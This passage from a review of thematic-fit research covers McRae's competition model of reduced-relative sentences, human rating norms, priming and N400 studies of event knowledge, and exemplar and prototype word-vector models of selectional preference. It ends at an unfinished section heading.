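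When the beginning stopped at the verb, students treated it as a reduced relative in 22.4% of cases after a good patient such as "crook" and in 1.0% after a good agent such as "cop". The count includes endings like "The criminal convicted himself", where the subject is also the patient. Reduced relatives made up 74% of all endings after "by", 87% after "the" and 99% once the detective appeared. Before the detective appeared, good patients led to more reduced relatives than good agents did.

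### The competition model

So people use event knowledge when they have time to write, as every theory predicted. The more important question was whether the same knowledge, with the same influence, could explain reading at normal speed. To test this, McRae and colleagues needed a model that turns clues into numbers.

In their competition model, two readings of the sentence, the main clause and the reduced relative, compete for support. At the verb there are three clues:

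- Main clause bias. In a corpus study of similar verbs, 92% of sentences that began with a noun phrase and an "-ed" verb continued as main clauses and 8% as reduced relatives. The values are therefore .92 and .08 for every sentence.
- Thematic fit. This is the noun's rating minus 1, so that the scale starts at 0. The rating as patient supports the reduced relative and the rating as agent supports the main clause. For good patients the averages are 5.0 and 1.0, and for good agents 1.5 and 5.3.
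- Verb tense. This reflects how often the verb's "-ed" form is a participle rather than a past tense. On average it gives .67 to the reduced relative and .33 to the main clause.

The model first rescales each clue so that its values for the two readings add up to 1. For a good patient, thematic fit gives the reduced relative 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.0), or .83. For a good agent it gives 1.5 / (1.5 + 5.3), or .22. The model then multiplies each clue by a weight and adds up the results.

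| Clue | Weight | Value for the reduced relative, good patient | Value for the reduced relative, good agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main clause bias | .5094 | .08 | .08 |
| Thematic fit | .3684 | .83 | .22 |
| Verb tense | .1222 | .67 | .67 |
| Weighted sum | | .43 | .20 |

The main clause has the remaining share, .57 after a good patient such as "crook" and .80 after a good agent. This is the larger share in both cases, but only slightly so after "crook".

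Next comes feedback. Each reading strengthens the clues that favour it, in proportion to its current support:

new value = old value × (1 + weight × support for the reading)

The model then rescales the clues and adds them up again. Because the main clause has more support, it gains more from each round. With the average values in the table, one round of feedback lowers support for the reduced relative from .43 to about .42 after a good patient, and from .20 to about .18 after a good agent. Support shifts quickly towards the main clause after a good agent but stays divided for longer after a good patient. McRae and colleagues ran the competition for 20 to 40 rounds and averaged the results. The reduced relative ended with 22.0% of the support after good patients and 2.7% after good agents, close to the rates at which students had written reduced relatives, 22.4% and 1.0%.

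This agreement is weak evidence by itself, because the weights came from the same data. The researchers tried more than 900,000 combinations of weights for each number of rounds they tested and averaged the ones that came closest to the students' endings. The ratings do account for the difference between "cop" and "crook", since main clause bias and verb tense are identical for both, but three adjustable weights can easily fit two percentages. The researchers themselves say the match is not surprising. A stronger test was to keep the weights fixed and predict something else.

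### Predicting reading times

Students read the sentences on a screen two words at a time, pressing a button to reveal each new pair. Everyone also read versions with "who was", which have no ambiguity. The difference in time between the two versions shows how much the ambiguity cost. These are the average costs in milliseconds:

| Words on the screen | After a good agent ("The cop") | After a good patient ("The crook") |
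|---|---|---|
| arrested by | 24 | 61 |
| the detective | 44 | 32 |
| was guilty | 49 | −1 |

(For the good agents, a summary in the same paper gives 42 and 44 in the last two rows, but the averages reported there fit 44 and 49.)

In the competition model, reading time depends on how long the two readings stay close, which explains why the better clue slowed readers more at the start. After "The crook arrested by", the main clause bias favours one reading, while thematic fit, the verb's tense and the word "by" favour the other. The two stay close for a long time, and the correct reading, the reduced relative, ends slightly ahead at .62. After "The cop arrested by", the model settles quickly on the main clause, leaving the reduced relative at .20, and the difficulty comes later, when "was guilty" makes the main clause impossible. People's reading times followed the same pattern.

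The researchers represented the garden-path theory by changing only the timing in their model. In this two-stage version, the main clause bias acts alone at "arrested by", and thematic fit, verb tense and "by" take effect one screen later. It predicts no slowdown at "arrested by" for good patients, but readers slowed by 61 milliseconds there. It also predicts a large slowdown on the next two screens, where readers were recovering. Its typical error was 19.35 rounds of competition, compared with 4.60 for the version without a delay.

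A much shorter delay is harder to rule out. When the researchers held the other clues back for only four rounds, which they estimate at 10 to 25 milliseconds, the error was 5.34. They then fitted each version's weights to the reading times, and the errors became nearly equal, at 2.61 without a delay and 2.77 with one. With the new weights, the version without a delay still predicted that 22% of the endings after a good patient would be reduced relatives, which matched what the students had written. The delayed version predicted at least 55%.

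The case against a short delay therefore rests on the assumption that people weigh clues the same way when they write endings as when they read. McRae and colleagues defend this assumption as the simpler hypothesis, to keep until there is a reason to add a delay. They concede that either theory can fit almost any pattern of reading times if researchers may set the weights freely for each task. Their model does not explain how readers come up with the two structures. The evidence is strong against a delay of a whole word or more, but not against a delay of a few hundredths of a second.

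The more lasting result for later work with language models is that ratings from a slow, deliberate questionnaire predicted, to within a few hundredths of a second, where other people would hesitate when reading. The ratings are therefore more than opinions about sentences, but this result does not show where the knowledge behind them came from, because counting the subjects and objects of "arrest" would also separate cops from crooks. Holding animacy constant rules out the broad categories of the 1960s as an explanation, but people could still have learned about cops either from arrests or from sentences about arrests.

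### Instruments, locations and priming

In 2001, Ferretti, McRae and Andrea Hatherell extended the ratings to two more roles, instruments and locations. Fifty-eight students used the same scale of 1 to 7. Alshemali and colleagues report that the researchers listed several objects and asked how common it is for people to use each one "to perform the eating action". They also listed several places and asked how commonly people eat there.

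Researchers used the ratings to choose materials for priming experiments, which test whether one word makes people faster at responding to the next. If a verb calls up knowledge of an event, it should speed up responses to the names of typical participants. Verbs on their own sped up responses to typical agents ("arresting" and "cop"), patients ("arresting" and "criminal") and instruments ("stirred" and "spoon"), but not to typical locations ("swam" and "ocean").

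Word association alone would explain the first three results, since "arrest" is associated with both cops and criminals. A further experiment in the series tested this explanation by having people hear a fragment such as "She arrested the" or "She was arrested by the" and then read a noun aloud. They read "crook" faster only after "She arrested the", and "cop" faster only after "She was arrested by the". Both fragments contain "arrest", so association alone should have sped up both nouns after either one. People had combined the verb with the grammar to work out which role was still empty.

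The missing effect for locations is harder to interpret. Ferretti and colleagues took it as a sign that locations, unlike agents, patients and instruments, are not arguments of the verb. In the same year, McRae, Hare and colleagues tested the reverse direction, from noun to verb, in *Activating Verbs from Typical Agents, Patients, Instruments, and Locations via Event Schemas*. A noun appeared for a fifth of a second, and people then read a verb aloud. They were faster after typical nouns in all four roles: by 18 milliseconds for agents ("nun" and "praying"), 22 for patients ("dice" and "rolled"), 16 for instruments ("shovel" and "digging") and 18 for locations ("arena" and "skating"). A later repetition with a longer gap between the words gave effects of similar size, which makes it unlikely that people were linking the verb back to the noun after seeing both.

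"Arena" calls up "skating", but "swam" does not call up "ocean". The researchers' explanation is that the ratings had measured the wrong thing. Raters gave "studio" 6.5 out of 7 as a place to draw because drawing in a studio is very common, but people draw in many other places too, so the word "draw" gives little reason to expect a studio. To check this, the researchers had 20 people list up to ten places for each event and scored each place by how many people named it and how early, up to a maximum of 200. The verbs and locations from the earlier experiment averaged 44. The pairs in the new experiment averaged 114, scored from lists people had made of what happens in each place.

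This difference affects comparisons between language models and these norms. A model's next-word probability corresponds to the question of where people draw, while the rating measures how common it is to draw in a studio. A model that spreads its probability over studios, classrooms, kitchens and parks could give each a low value even though raters scored them all high.

The researchers also considered whether these effects require event knowledge. Older theories of memory describe a network of linked words in which activity spreads from one word to its neighbours. In early networks that included verbs, the link from a verb to its agent specified little more than "animate". Such a network could not explain the results, because the related and unrelated pairs did not differ in these general features. A network with a separate link for every pair, such as chainsaw and cutting, could explain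 them. People might form these links by watching events or by noticing which words occur together in speech and text, and priming by single words does not show which.

### Padó's norms and the sets in use today

Ulrike Padó collected a further set of ratings, for 414 combinations of verb, noun and role, in the 2000s while developing a probabilistic model of thematic fit. One hundred native English-speaking volunteers rated the combinations in four lists with different random orders, because the same noun and verb can occur in more than one role and one answer might influence the other.

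*Where's the Learning in Representation Learning for Compositional Semantics* (2022) explains that the items for each verb included its three most frequent subjects and three most frequent objects in each of the underlying corpora. These items are more natural than the polarized pairs of the reading experiments, but they also help any program that learns by counting, because every noun has already occurred with its verb, which was not true of most of the plausible objects in Resnik's first test.

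These are the sets that later studies have used most:

| Norms | Roles | Combinations | Raters | How the researchers chose the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | agent, patient | 1,444 | 36 for the 1998 reading experiment | several studies, with differing criteria |
| Ferretti, instruments | instrument | 248 | 58 for both Ferretti sets | for priming experiments |
| Ferretti, locations | location | 274 | 58 for both Ferretti sets | for priming experiments |
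| Padó | mainly agent and patient | 414 | 100 | frequent subjects and objects in corpora |

The 40 verbs of the reading experiment account for only 160 ratings in the McRae set, because each verb has two nouns, each rated in two roles. The other ratings come from other studies, which *Where's the Learning in Representation Learning for Compositional Semantics* describes as overlapping considerably.

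### What the ratings leave out

The published lists leave out the wording of the questions, which sometimes fixed the sense of the verb. In "to fire someone", "fire" almost certainly means "dismiss", so employees scored 6.4 as patients. In a bare list, "fire" could just as easily mean shooting a gun or baking pottery. A program that scores employees low because "fire" mostly refers to guns in its training text gets the item wrong, although it may score them high for "dismiss".

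The scale also runs from very uncommon to very common, with no rating for impossible events. A crook as an agent of "arrest" and a newborn as an agent of "carry" both scored 1.2, although a crook could arrest someone in unusual circumstances and a newborn cannot carry anyone. A judge scored 1.3 as a patient of "sentence", though judges are occasionally sentenced.

Readers seem to treat the two cases differently. *Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs* describes an experiment in which Tessa Warren and Kerry McConnell tracked people's eyes as they read about a man using a strainer to drain spaghetti, a blow-dryer to dry it, which is odd but possible, or a photo to blackmail it. Readers slowed down as soon as they reached "spaghetti" in the blackmail sentence, but the blow-dryer sentence affected them somewhat later. Warren and McConnell concluded that a verb's selectional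 restrictions have a privileged place in comprehension, much as Boland argued. Other experiments have found that readers also use ordinary event knowledge quickly, so the size of the gap is in dispute. The ratings don't help settle this, because they put both kinds of event at the bottom of the same scale.

Each rating concerns one noun, with the other participant given only as "someone", so the raters had to imagine the rest of the event. A gambler has one score as an agent of "manipulate", whether shrewd or naive, and a motorbike has one score as a patient of "ride", whether the rider is a man or a small girl.

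## Expectations from whole events, 2003 to 2019

From 2003 onwards, listening and reading experiments showed that what people expect after a verb depends on the verb together with who is acting and what tool they are using. A single score for a verb and a noun leaves out the actor and the tool.

### Looking at the beer

The early evidence came from tracking people's eyes while they looked at a picture and listened to a sentence. Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide had shown in 1999 that listeners can anticipate what a sentence will mention. One of their pictures contained a boy, a cake and several inedible things. People looked at the cake more after "The boy will eat" than after "The boy will move", even before they heard "the cake". The verb's preference for edible patients is enough to explain this.

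In 2003 Kamide, Altmann and Haywood tested whether the agent, as well as the verb, affects what listeners expect. As Altmann and Mirković (2009) describe the study in *Incrementality and Prediction in Human Sentence Processing*, people saw a picture of a man, a small girl, a beer and some candy, and heard a sentence that began "The man will taste" or "The girl will taste". They looked at the beer more when the sentence was about the man, and at the candy more when it was about the girl. The verb alone can't explain this difference, since both beer and candy can be tasted.

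Kamide and colleagues also tested Japanese, in which the verb comes last and small markers show each noun's role. After hearing one noun marked as a possible giver and another marked as a possible recipient, people looked at something the first could hand to the second. They were anticipating a kind of event before they heard the verb.

In 2007, Altmann and Kamide tested whether anticipatory looks come from guessing the next word, using a picture of a cat, some mice and a pile of feathers. People looked more at the mice when they heard that the cat "will kill all of the", and more at the feathers when they heard that it "has killed all of the". Counts of the usual objects of "kill" would not predict looks at the feathers, but a cat leaves feathers behind after killing a bird.

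These experiments make the task easier than ordinary reading. Chow, Momma and colleagues (2016) point out in *Prediction as memory retrieval* that a picture shows a few candidates to the listener, who does not have to retrieve them from long-term memory.

### Mechanics, journalists and shampoo

Reading experiments test expectations without pictures. *Effects of Event Knowledge in Processing Verbal Arguments* (Bicknell and colleagues, 2010) used verbs whose typical patient depends on the agent. A mechanic who checks something probably checks brakes, and a journalist probably checks spelling. The study compared sentences that matched these expectations with sentences that did not, such as one about a journalist checking brakes. Every event was possible, and both "brakes" and "spelling" suit "check".

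In one experiment people read at their own pace, as in the study of cops and crooks, and they read the word after the patient faster when the agent, verb and patient matched. In another, electrodes on the scalp recorded the N400, a negative wave in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it with sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks", in which "socks" produced a much larger wave than "butter" did (Mankowitz, 2023, *Category Mistakes Electrified*). Nearly every word produces an N400, and the wave is larger when the context prepares the reader less for the word. Bicknell and colleagues found that the match between agent, verb and patient affected the N400 on the patient itself, one word earlier than it affected reading times.

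Readers had to combine the agent with the verb. Bicknell and colleagues collected separate judgements to check whether the agents and patients were directly linked, so that "mechanic" would make people think of brakes whatever the verb. The judgements ruled out this simpler explanation.

Instruments have the same effect. In *Event-Based Plausibility Immediately Influences On-Line Language Comprehension*, Matsuki and colleagues (2011) gave people sentences in which Donna used either shampoo or a hose to wash something. People read "hair" faster after "shampoo" than after "hose". A second experiment showed that a direct link between shampoo and hair could not explain this. A third repeated the first with eye tracking and found that the instrument affected how long people's eyes first rested on "hair", which is about as early as an effect on reading can appear.

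These results rule out any account in which each verb has one fixed list of good patients. They don't show that event knowledge must come from outside text. A program could count how often mechanics check brakes, just as Resnik's program counted what people drink, though three-word combinations are much rarer than pairs. Researchers have since used the mechanic and journalist sentences to test models that combine word vectors.

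### Priming in six relations

Hare and colleagues (2009), in *Activating Event Knowledge*, compared people with two counting models directly. They used priming, as in the earlier work with verbs, but this time both words were nouns, and the first named an event, a location or an instrument. People responded faster to the second word in five of the six relations tested:

- an event and the people at it ("sale" and "shopper")
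- an event and the objects at it ("trip" and "luggage")
- a location and the people or animals found there ("hospital" and "doctor")
- a location and the objects found there ("barn" and "hay")
- an instrument and the things people use it on ("key" and "door")

The sixth relation, between an instrument and the people who use it ("hose" and "gardener"), produced no priming. This may be because many people who are not gardeners use hoses, so "hose" gives little reason to expect a gardener.

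The first model, latent semantic analysis (LSA), compresses a table of how often each word occurs in each document, so that words from similar documents have similar representations. The second, BEAGLE, builds a word's representation sentence by sentence from the surrounding words and their order. LSA predicted priming in all six relations, but BEAGLE predicted it only in the five where it occurred.

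The comparison favours BEAGLE, but only narrowly. The two models differ on a single relation, for which people showed no priming, and any model that predicted priming for every pair of related words would get the other five relations right. BEAGLE also differs from LSA both in using sentences rather than documents and in recording word order, and the result does not show which of these helped. Hare and colleagues concluded that relations based on events are part of what people know about words, and accepted that this account has much in common with models like LSA and BEAGLE. BEAGLE learns only from text, so its success adds to the doubt about whether priming by single words can show where people's knowledge comes from.

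Results from whole passages can be just as ambiguous. *Elaboration over a Discourse Facilitates Retrieval in Sentence Processing* describes a study of short stories. In one, a football player is knocked unconscious twice but still scores the winning "touchdown", "helmet" or "license". The N400 was smallest for "touchdown" and largest for "license". "Helmet" fell in between, although a player cannot score one. The story may have called up knowledge of football games, including helmets, or the result may reflect only that "helmet" often appears near other words in the story.

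### Are selectional restrictions a separate kind of knowledge?

If readers combine everything they know about an event as they go, there may be no need for a special class of rules about which nouns a verb allows. The evidence for keeping such a class comes from the timing of readers' reactions. Rayner, Warren and colleagues, in *The Effect of Plausibility on Eye Movements in Reading* (2004), tracked the eyes of 36 students who read sentences in three versions:

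- Plausible: "John used a knife to chop the large carrots for dinner."
- Implausible: "John used an axe to chop the large carrots for dinner."
- Anomalous: "John used a pump to inflate the large carrots for dinner."

People chop carrots, and they chop things with axes, but they do not chop carrots with axes. In the anomalous version, the verb alone rules out the carrots. The table gives averages over all 30 such sets, with times in milliseconds.

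| Measure | Plausible | Implausible | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (normal) | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Time on the noun ("carrots") before the eyes first left it | 286 | 289 | 306 |
| Time from reaching the noun to moving past it, including rereading | 297 | 310 | 332 |
| The same for the next words ("for dinner") | 325 | 362 | 493 |
| Readers who looked back from those words | 3% | 6% | 23% |

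Readers slowed down immediately when the sentence described inflating carrots. The axe did not affect how long they first spent on "carrots". It had a small, not quite significant effect on the time before they moved past the word, and a clear effect only at "for dinner".

Rayner and colleagues concluded only that readers may notice severe problems sooner than mild ones, although the result looks like evidence of a separate, faster check on the verb's restrictions. Their anomalous sentences were also the least plausible, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of breaking a restriction from the effect of being implausible. Warren and McConnell tried to separate the two in 2007 with their spaghetti sentences, in which the blow-dryer and the blackmail are both extremely unlikely but only the blackmail breaks a restriction. The blackmail slowed readers more, but the two were about equally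 disruptive on measures of looking back, so the special status that Warren and McConnell claimed for selectional restrictions did not hold on every measure.

In both experiments, the odd sentences also differ in another way. A reader needs only the verb and the noun to see that something is wrong with "inflate the carrots" or "blackmail the spaghetti". Noticing the problem with the axe or the blow-dryer requires combining the instrument with the verb and the noun, which might take longer even if both judgments use the same kind of knowledge.

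Matsuki and colleagues showed that readers can quickly combine an instrument, a verb and an object. The effect of shampoo appeared on the first fixation, although the sentences broke no selectional restriction, and they concluded that selectional restrictions are best thought of as knowledge about events. Their materials may have contributed to the early effect, because "hair" is easy to guess after "used the shampoo to wash", whereas many foods could follow "used a knife to chop". The early effect may reflect how fast people read a word they expected, and the late effect in the knife sentences may reflect how long they take to notice that an unexpected word is also odd.

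Studies of brain responses have supported both sides. Mankowitz describes an experiment by Peter Hagoort and colleagues in which Dutch participants read that Dutch trains are "yellow", which is true, "white", which is false, or "sour", which makes no sense. "White" and "sour" produced N400s with the same timing and nearly the same size, slightly larger for "sour". Carolin Dudschig and colleagues found much the same with sentences that called zebras, ladybirds or journeys stripy. These results are some evidence against a separate brain response to broken selectional restrictions.

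Paczynski and Kuperberg (2012) did find a difference. They used passive sentences, in which the agent comes after the verb, and compared agents that conflicted with world knowledge with agents that broke the verb's requirement for a living thing. Invented examples are "The guitar was played by the drummer" and "The guitar was played by the drum", respectively. Living agents that conflicted with world knowledge produced a much smaller N400 when they were related to the rest of the sentence. Relatedness did not reduce the N400 for inanimate agents. So broad features such as being alive may matter more than knowledge about drummers, at least when people are judging plausibility, as these readers were.

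The experiments show that violations of selectional restrictions usually disrupt reading more, and often sooner, than possible but unlikely events do. They do not show that readers store these restrictions as rules separate from their knowledge of events, because a reader who knew only about events would also find inflating carrots stranger than chopping them with an axe.

### Swapping the waitress and the customer

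People combine participants with a verb quickly, but they seem slower to use the participants' roles to predict a verb they have not yet read. Chow and colleagues reported this delay in an earlier study, using sentences in which both nouns come before the verb. They measured each verb's predictability by its cloze probability, the share of people who supply that word when they complete the sentence themselves.

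In one set of sentences, a restaurant owner forgot "which customer the waitress had served" or "which waitress the customer had served". People supply "served" far more often in the first version, but the N400 at "served" did not differ between the two. In another set, the researchers changed one noun, so that a landlord had evicted either a tenant or a realtor. The difference in cloze probability was the same size as before, but this time the N400 clearly differed.

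A third comparison kept the same words but moved them between clauses, as in "The exterminator inquired which neighbor the landlord had evicted" and "The neighbor inquired which exterminator the landlord had evicted". Here too the N400 differed. Readers' first predictions therefore depend on the verb's own arguments, treated as an unordered set, rather than on every word nearby. Chow and colleagues call this set a "bag of arguments". Their account falls between the two main explanations in research on thematic fit, because readers need grammar to know which nouns belong to the verb but at this stage aren't yet using the information about who does what.

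Readers do notice the swap. In a Mandarin version with a cop and a thief, "The thief arrested the cop" produced no larger N400 than the normal sentence, but it did produce a larger P600, a later, positive wave that often appears when readers detect something wrong. The roles also affect the N400 if readers have more time. When "yesterday afternoon" came between the nouns and the verb, the swap changed the N400, but only where it strongly changed how predictable the verb was. Time also mattered in Japanese two-word phrases. "Bee" with a subject marker followed by "sting" means that the bee stings, and with an object marker it means that something stings the bee. The N400 differed between the two when the verb came 1,200 milliseconds after the noun, but not when it came after 800.

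Other methods also point to a delay. In a study by Anuenue Kukona and colleagues, people who heard "Toby arrests the" were as likely to look at a police officer as at a crook, although Toby was already the one making the arrest. When Chow and colleagues asked people to complete sentences under time pressure, some produced a verb that fitted the reversed roles, but did so less often when they took longer to answer.

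Researchers explain the delay in several ways:

- **Temptation.** An older explanation is that readers briefly settle on the plausible meaning, in which the waitress serves the customer, and notice the clash with the grammar afterwards. Chow and colleagues object that this process can begin only once the verb has arrived, so extra time before the verb should make no difference, and it does.
- **Structured event knowledge.** Kim, Oines and Sikos (2015) argue that readers' predictions come from structured knowledge of events, including which participants typically play which roles. On this view, a waitress and a customer bring to mind a serving event strongly enough to make "served" tempting even in the wrong arrangement. Chow and colleagues agree that event knowledge is involved, and disagree about why the roles matter so little at first.
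- **Reliability.** Kuperberg (2016) suggests that readers rely on whichever clues have been most informative. Waitresses usually serve customers, but customers do all sorts of things to waitresses, such as pay or criticize them. With the roles reversed, the roles are a poor guide to the verb, and readers fall back on the set of nouns. Chow and colleagues checked this against their materials. The most popular completion accounted for 23.8% of answers in the reversed sentences and 22.6% in the corresponding sentences with a replaced noun, so the reversed contexts were no vaguer than the others.
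- **Slow retrieval from memory.** Chow and colleagues prefer this explanation, while conceding that they lack strong evidence for it. They compare two sums, 37 × 54 and 2000 − 2. Both have the answer 1998, but the first takes longer to work out. People may store a restaurant visit as an event with a server and someone served, without labels such as "agent" that apply to every event. The nouns then quickly call up events that involve both people, and a slower search has to check who does what in each.

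The last explanation fits the theory that each verb has its own roles, such as arrester and arrestee. It also explains why people can use roles early in sentences like "The crook arrested by the detective", where the verb has already appeared, so the reader knows which specific roles to consider.

Researchers have since run neural networks on the same materials. They can compare a model with either the N400s of people reading at normal speed or the sentences people write when they have time.

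### Words as cues

The experiments on mechanics and shampoo are a problem for the idea that people keep word meanings in a mental dictionary. If the entry for "check" is to explain what readers expect, it must record that mechanics check brakes and journalists check spelling, and the entry for "wash" must cover shampoo and hoses. The number of combinations multiplies with each added participant. One could instead leave all such facts out of the dictionary, but the experiments give no principled basis for deciding which facts to exclude, and the entries would end up nearly empty.

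Elman (2009), in *On the Meaning of Words and Dinosaur Bones*, proposed giving up the mental dictionary altogether. Johnson-Laird had already argued that selectional restrictions are part of people's general knowledge, and Elman extended this to the rest of what people know about words. The title comes from the psychologist David Rumelhart's comparison of a listener to a palaeontologist who reconstructs a dinosaur from a few bones and a good deal of knowledge about dinosaurs. Words, like the bones, are cues from which the listener reconstructs an event.

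Elman had a working example in the simple recurrent network, which he introduced in 1990. It processes a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word, and at each step it receives its own previous internal state along with the new word. A word is an input that changes the network's state, rather than a stored item like a dictionary entry, and the same word can lead to different states depending on what came before. When Elman trained such networks on sentences, their internal states for different words fell into groups, such as nouns and verbs, and then into finer groups by meaning.

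That network dealt only with words. In *A Model of Event Knowledge* (2019), Elman and McRae built one that learns about events. They had presented an early version in a 2017 conference paper with the same title. The network takes a single activity as input, such as John cutting something in a restaurant, and has one unit for each possible agent, patient, action, instrument or setting. One part learns which of these go together and can fill in whatever is missing. The other part predicts the next activity.

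In one simulation, the network learned separately about restaurants, about cutting wood in a forest, and about accidents with knives and axes. When it received the new sequence "John is in a restaurant, John cuts himself", it activated the knife, which was not in the input, and predicted that John would bleed. When the sequence placed John in the forest instead, it activated the axe and predicted a fatal wound.

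Another simulation reproduced the main finding of Bicknell and colleagues with the verb "save". After "shopper" and "saved", the network's strongest prediction for the patient was money, and after "lifeguard" and "saved" it was a person. Because saving money was the more common event in the training examples, as it is in written text, money also became more active after "lifeguard", though it stayed below the person. Elman and McRae suggested testing people at different delays to see whether they show the same rise.

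The network could also combine events that it had learned separately. It had learned about a love affair, meals in restaurants, and attacks, most of which involved guns. When the jealous husband attacked his rival in a restaurant, the network predicted a knife because one was already on the table, whereas a fixed script for attacks would have predicted a gun.

The main objection to the model concerns its training data. Elman and McRae wrote most of the training sequences by hand, so the "save" simulation shows that a network can combine an agent with a verb, but not that ordinary experience would teach it the right combinations. To address part of this problem, they asked people online to list up to twelve steps for each of 81 events, such as fixing a flat tyre, and trained the network on the lists. These lists are more varied, but the people who wrote them already had the knowledge the model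 is meant to acquire, and had already divided each event into steps.

The input also specifies the roles in advance, with separate units for agents and patients, so the network never has to work out from word order whether the waitress served or was served. Readers seem to take a moment to complete this step, and a language model that learns from text has to do it from the words alone.

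## Word vectors as models of thematic fit, 2007 to 2019

Resnik's program relied on a hand-built hierarchy of nouns to judge verb-object pairs it had not counted. From 2007, computational linguists replaced the hierarchy with word vectors built from text alone.

The verb "anglicize" occurs with only nine different objects in the British National Corpus, so counts alone cannot rank any others. Erk and colleagues wanted a model that gives high scores to "surname", which occurs with the verb, and to "word" and "spelling", which do not, but low scores to "cow" and "machine". More text would help with this verb but would not remove the problem, because most words in any collection are rare. In one of their tests, a program had to choose the better of two nouns for a verb, and it had counts for both nouns in only 4% of cases.

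### Comparing a new noun with familiar ones

A word vector is a list of numbers that records the contexts in which a word occurs. In the simplest kind, each number is a count of how often the word occurs near another particular word. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For count vectors, it ranges from 0, for words with no contexts in common, to 1, for words with the same contexts in the same proportions.

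Erk and colleagues use these vectors in what psychologists call an exemplar model, which stores examples and compares new cases with them. The program collects the nouns that occur in one slot, such as the object of "eat". It then scores a new noun by its average similarity to them:

fit(n) = Σ w(e) × sim(n, e) / Σ w(e)

Here e runs over the stored nouns, sim is the similarity between two vectors, and w is a weight, such as how often e occurs in the slot.

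Suppose, with invented numbers, that "eat" has occurred with "pizza" three times and with "apple" once. The vector for "bread" has a similarity of 0.8 to "pizza" and 0.6 to "apple". For "chef" the similarities are 0.2 and 0.1.

- bread: (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.75
- chef: (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.175

The program scores bread well above chef as something to eat, although neither appeared as the object of "eat" in its data. It needs no dictionary and can score any noun that is common enough to have a vector.

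### Vectors that record grammar

The method works only if the vectors separate the right nouns, and vectors that count nearby words often do not. In *Flexible, Corpus-Based Modelling of Human Plausibility Judgements* (Padó, Padó and Erk, 2007), the example is "hunter" and "deer". Both words turn up near "shoot" and "escape", so their vectors look alike, although people rate hunters 6.9 as agents of "shoot" and deer 1.0. The solution is to count each verb separately for each grammatical relation. These are the paper's illustrative counts:

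| Context | deer | hunter |
|---|---|---|
| near "shoot" | 10 | 10 |
| near "escape" | 12 | 12 |
| subject of "shoot" | 0 | 8 |
| object of "shoot" | 10 | 2 |
| subject of "escape" | 10 | 5 |
| object of "escape" | 2 | 7 |

With only the first two rows, the cosine between the words is 1. With the last four rows it is about 0.49.

The model agreed much better with human ratings when it used grammatical relations. Padó and colleagues compared two versions of it. One used a parser, a program that analyses the grammar of each sentence, and the other guessed the grammar from word order, treating words just before the verb as subjects and words just after it as objects. On Ulrike Padó's norms, the correlation with the ratings was ρ = .48 with the parser and .12 without it. Erk and colleagues later kept the parser for collecting the stored nouns and changed only the vectors. With the same similarity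 measure, vectors of grammatical relations reached .33 and vectors of nearby words .08.

Grammar made much less difference in an easier test, where the program had to distinguish a noun that occurred with a verb from a randomly chosen one, such as "succession" from "island" as the subject of "cause". The best version with grammatical relations was wrong in about 26% of cases, and the best version without them in about 27%. Topic is usually enough to reject a random noun. Topic doesn't help with the norms, which contain the same noun as both the agent and the patient of the same verb, so a program has to represent the difference between shooting and being shot.

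### Agreement with ratings, and the effect of word frequency

Erk and colleagues compared their model with Resnik's on ratings of Padó's 414 combinations and of 100 combinations from McRae and colleagues' reading experiment. Both models learned from the parsed British National Corpus.

| Model | ρ, Padó's 414 items | ρ, McRae's 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar model, cosine similarity | .47 | .20 |
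| Exemplar model, exponential similarity | .33 | .33 |
| Resnik's model | .32 | .12 |
| Frequency of the combination in the corpus | .09 | .10 |

Another table in the same paper gives .40 for the first entry. The exponential measure comes from psychological theories of categorization, in which similarity falls off steeply with distance. No single measure was best on both sets. Two people's ratings correlate at about .7, which Erk and colleagues treat as the highest correlation to expect from a program.

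Resnik's model did badly on the McRae items because all the nouns name people or animals. The model relies on classes from a word hierarchy, and in 60 of the 100 cases the class that determined its score was "entity", "person" or "physical object". These classes do not distinguish a hunter from a deer.

How often a combination occurs barely predicts how well people think it fits, as the last row of the table shows. People rate an official as a very good patient of "embarrass", but the combination occurs only once in the British National Corpus. Counting combinations had worked better in Keller and Lapata's study, which used the whole web and did best on common word pairs.

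The noun's own frequency matters more, because rare nouns have sparse, unreliable vectors. The median noun occurs 8,184 times in the corpus for Padó's set but only 1,356 times for the McRae set, which includes hand-picked nouns such as "wimp" and "bellboy". This difference probably explains part of the gap between the two columns. In the test with random nouns, error rates fell from about 45% on the rarest nouns to 25% on the most common ones with the better similarity measures, and from 80% to 20% with the worse ones. Compressing the vectors from 2,000 numbers to 500 removed most of this bias. A low correlation on the McRae norms therefore reflects sparse data on rare nouns as well as a lack of knowledge about events.

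### A prototype for each role

Marco Baroni and Alessandro Lenci proposed a simpler version in 2010, which became the standard method. Their program averages the vectors of a slot's most typical fillers to form a prototype, then scores a new noun by its cosine with that prototype. *Improving unsupervised vector-space thematic fit evaluation via role-filler prototype clustering* (Greenberg, Sayeed and Demberg, 2015) gives an example in which the program averages the vectors of the 20 nouns most typical as objects of "mash". The vector for "banana" should then be closer to the prototype than the vector for "milk".

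To find the typical fillers, the program compares the observed count O of a combination with the count E that chance would produce, given how common the words are:

score = O × log(O / E)

Suppose "pizza" occurs 200 times as the object of "eat" when chance predicts 10, and "thing" occurs 300 times when chance predicts 200. "Pizza" scores 200 × log₂(200/10) ≈ 864 and "thing" scores 300 × log₂(300/200) ≈ 175, so "pizza" counts as the more typical object even though it is less frequent. Baroni and Lenci's best model applies this formula to the number of different forms that a link between two words takes in text, rather than to how often the link occurs. The model was built from about 2.8 billion words from the web, Wikipedia and the British National Corpus, much more text than Erk used.

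The prototype and exemplar methods rank nouns for a single slot in the same order if every stored noun has the same weight and every vector has length 1. Under these conditions, the cosine with the average vector equals the average cosine divided by the length of the average vector, which is the same for every candidate. The methods then differ only when researchers compare scores across verbs, for example in a correlation over a whole set of norms. In that case, the division raises scores more for slots whose fillers differ widely from each other.

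### Several prototypes for one slot

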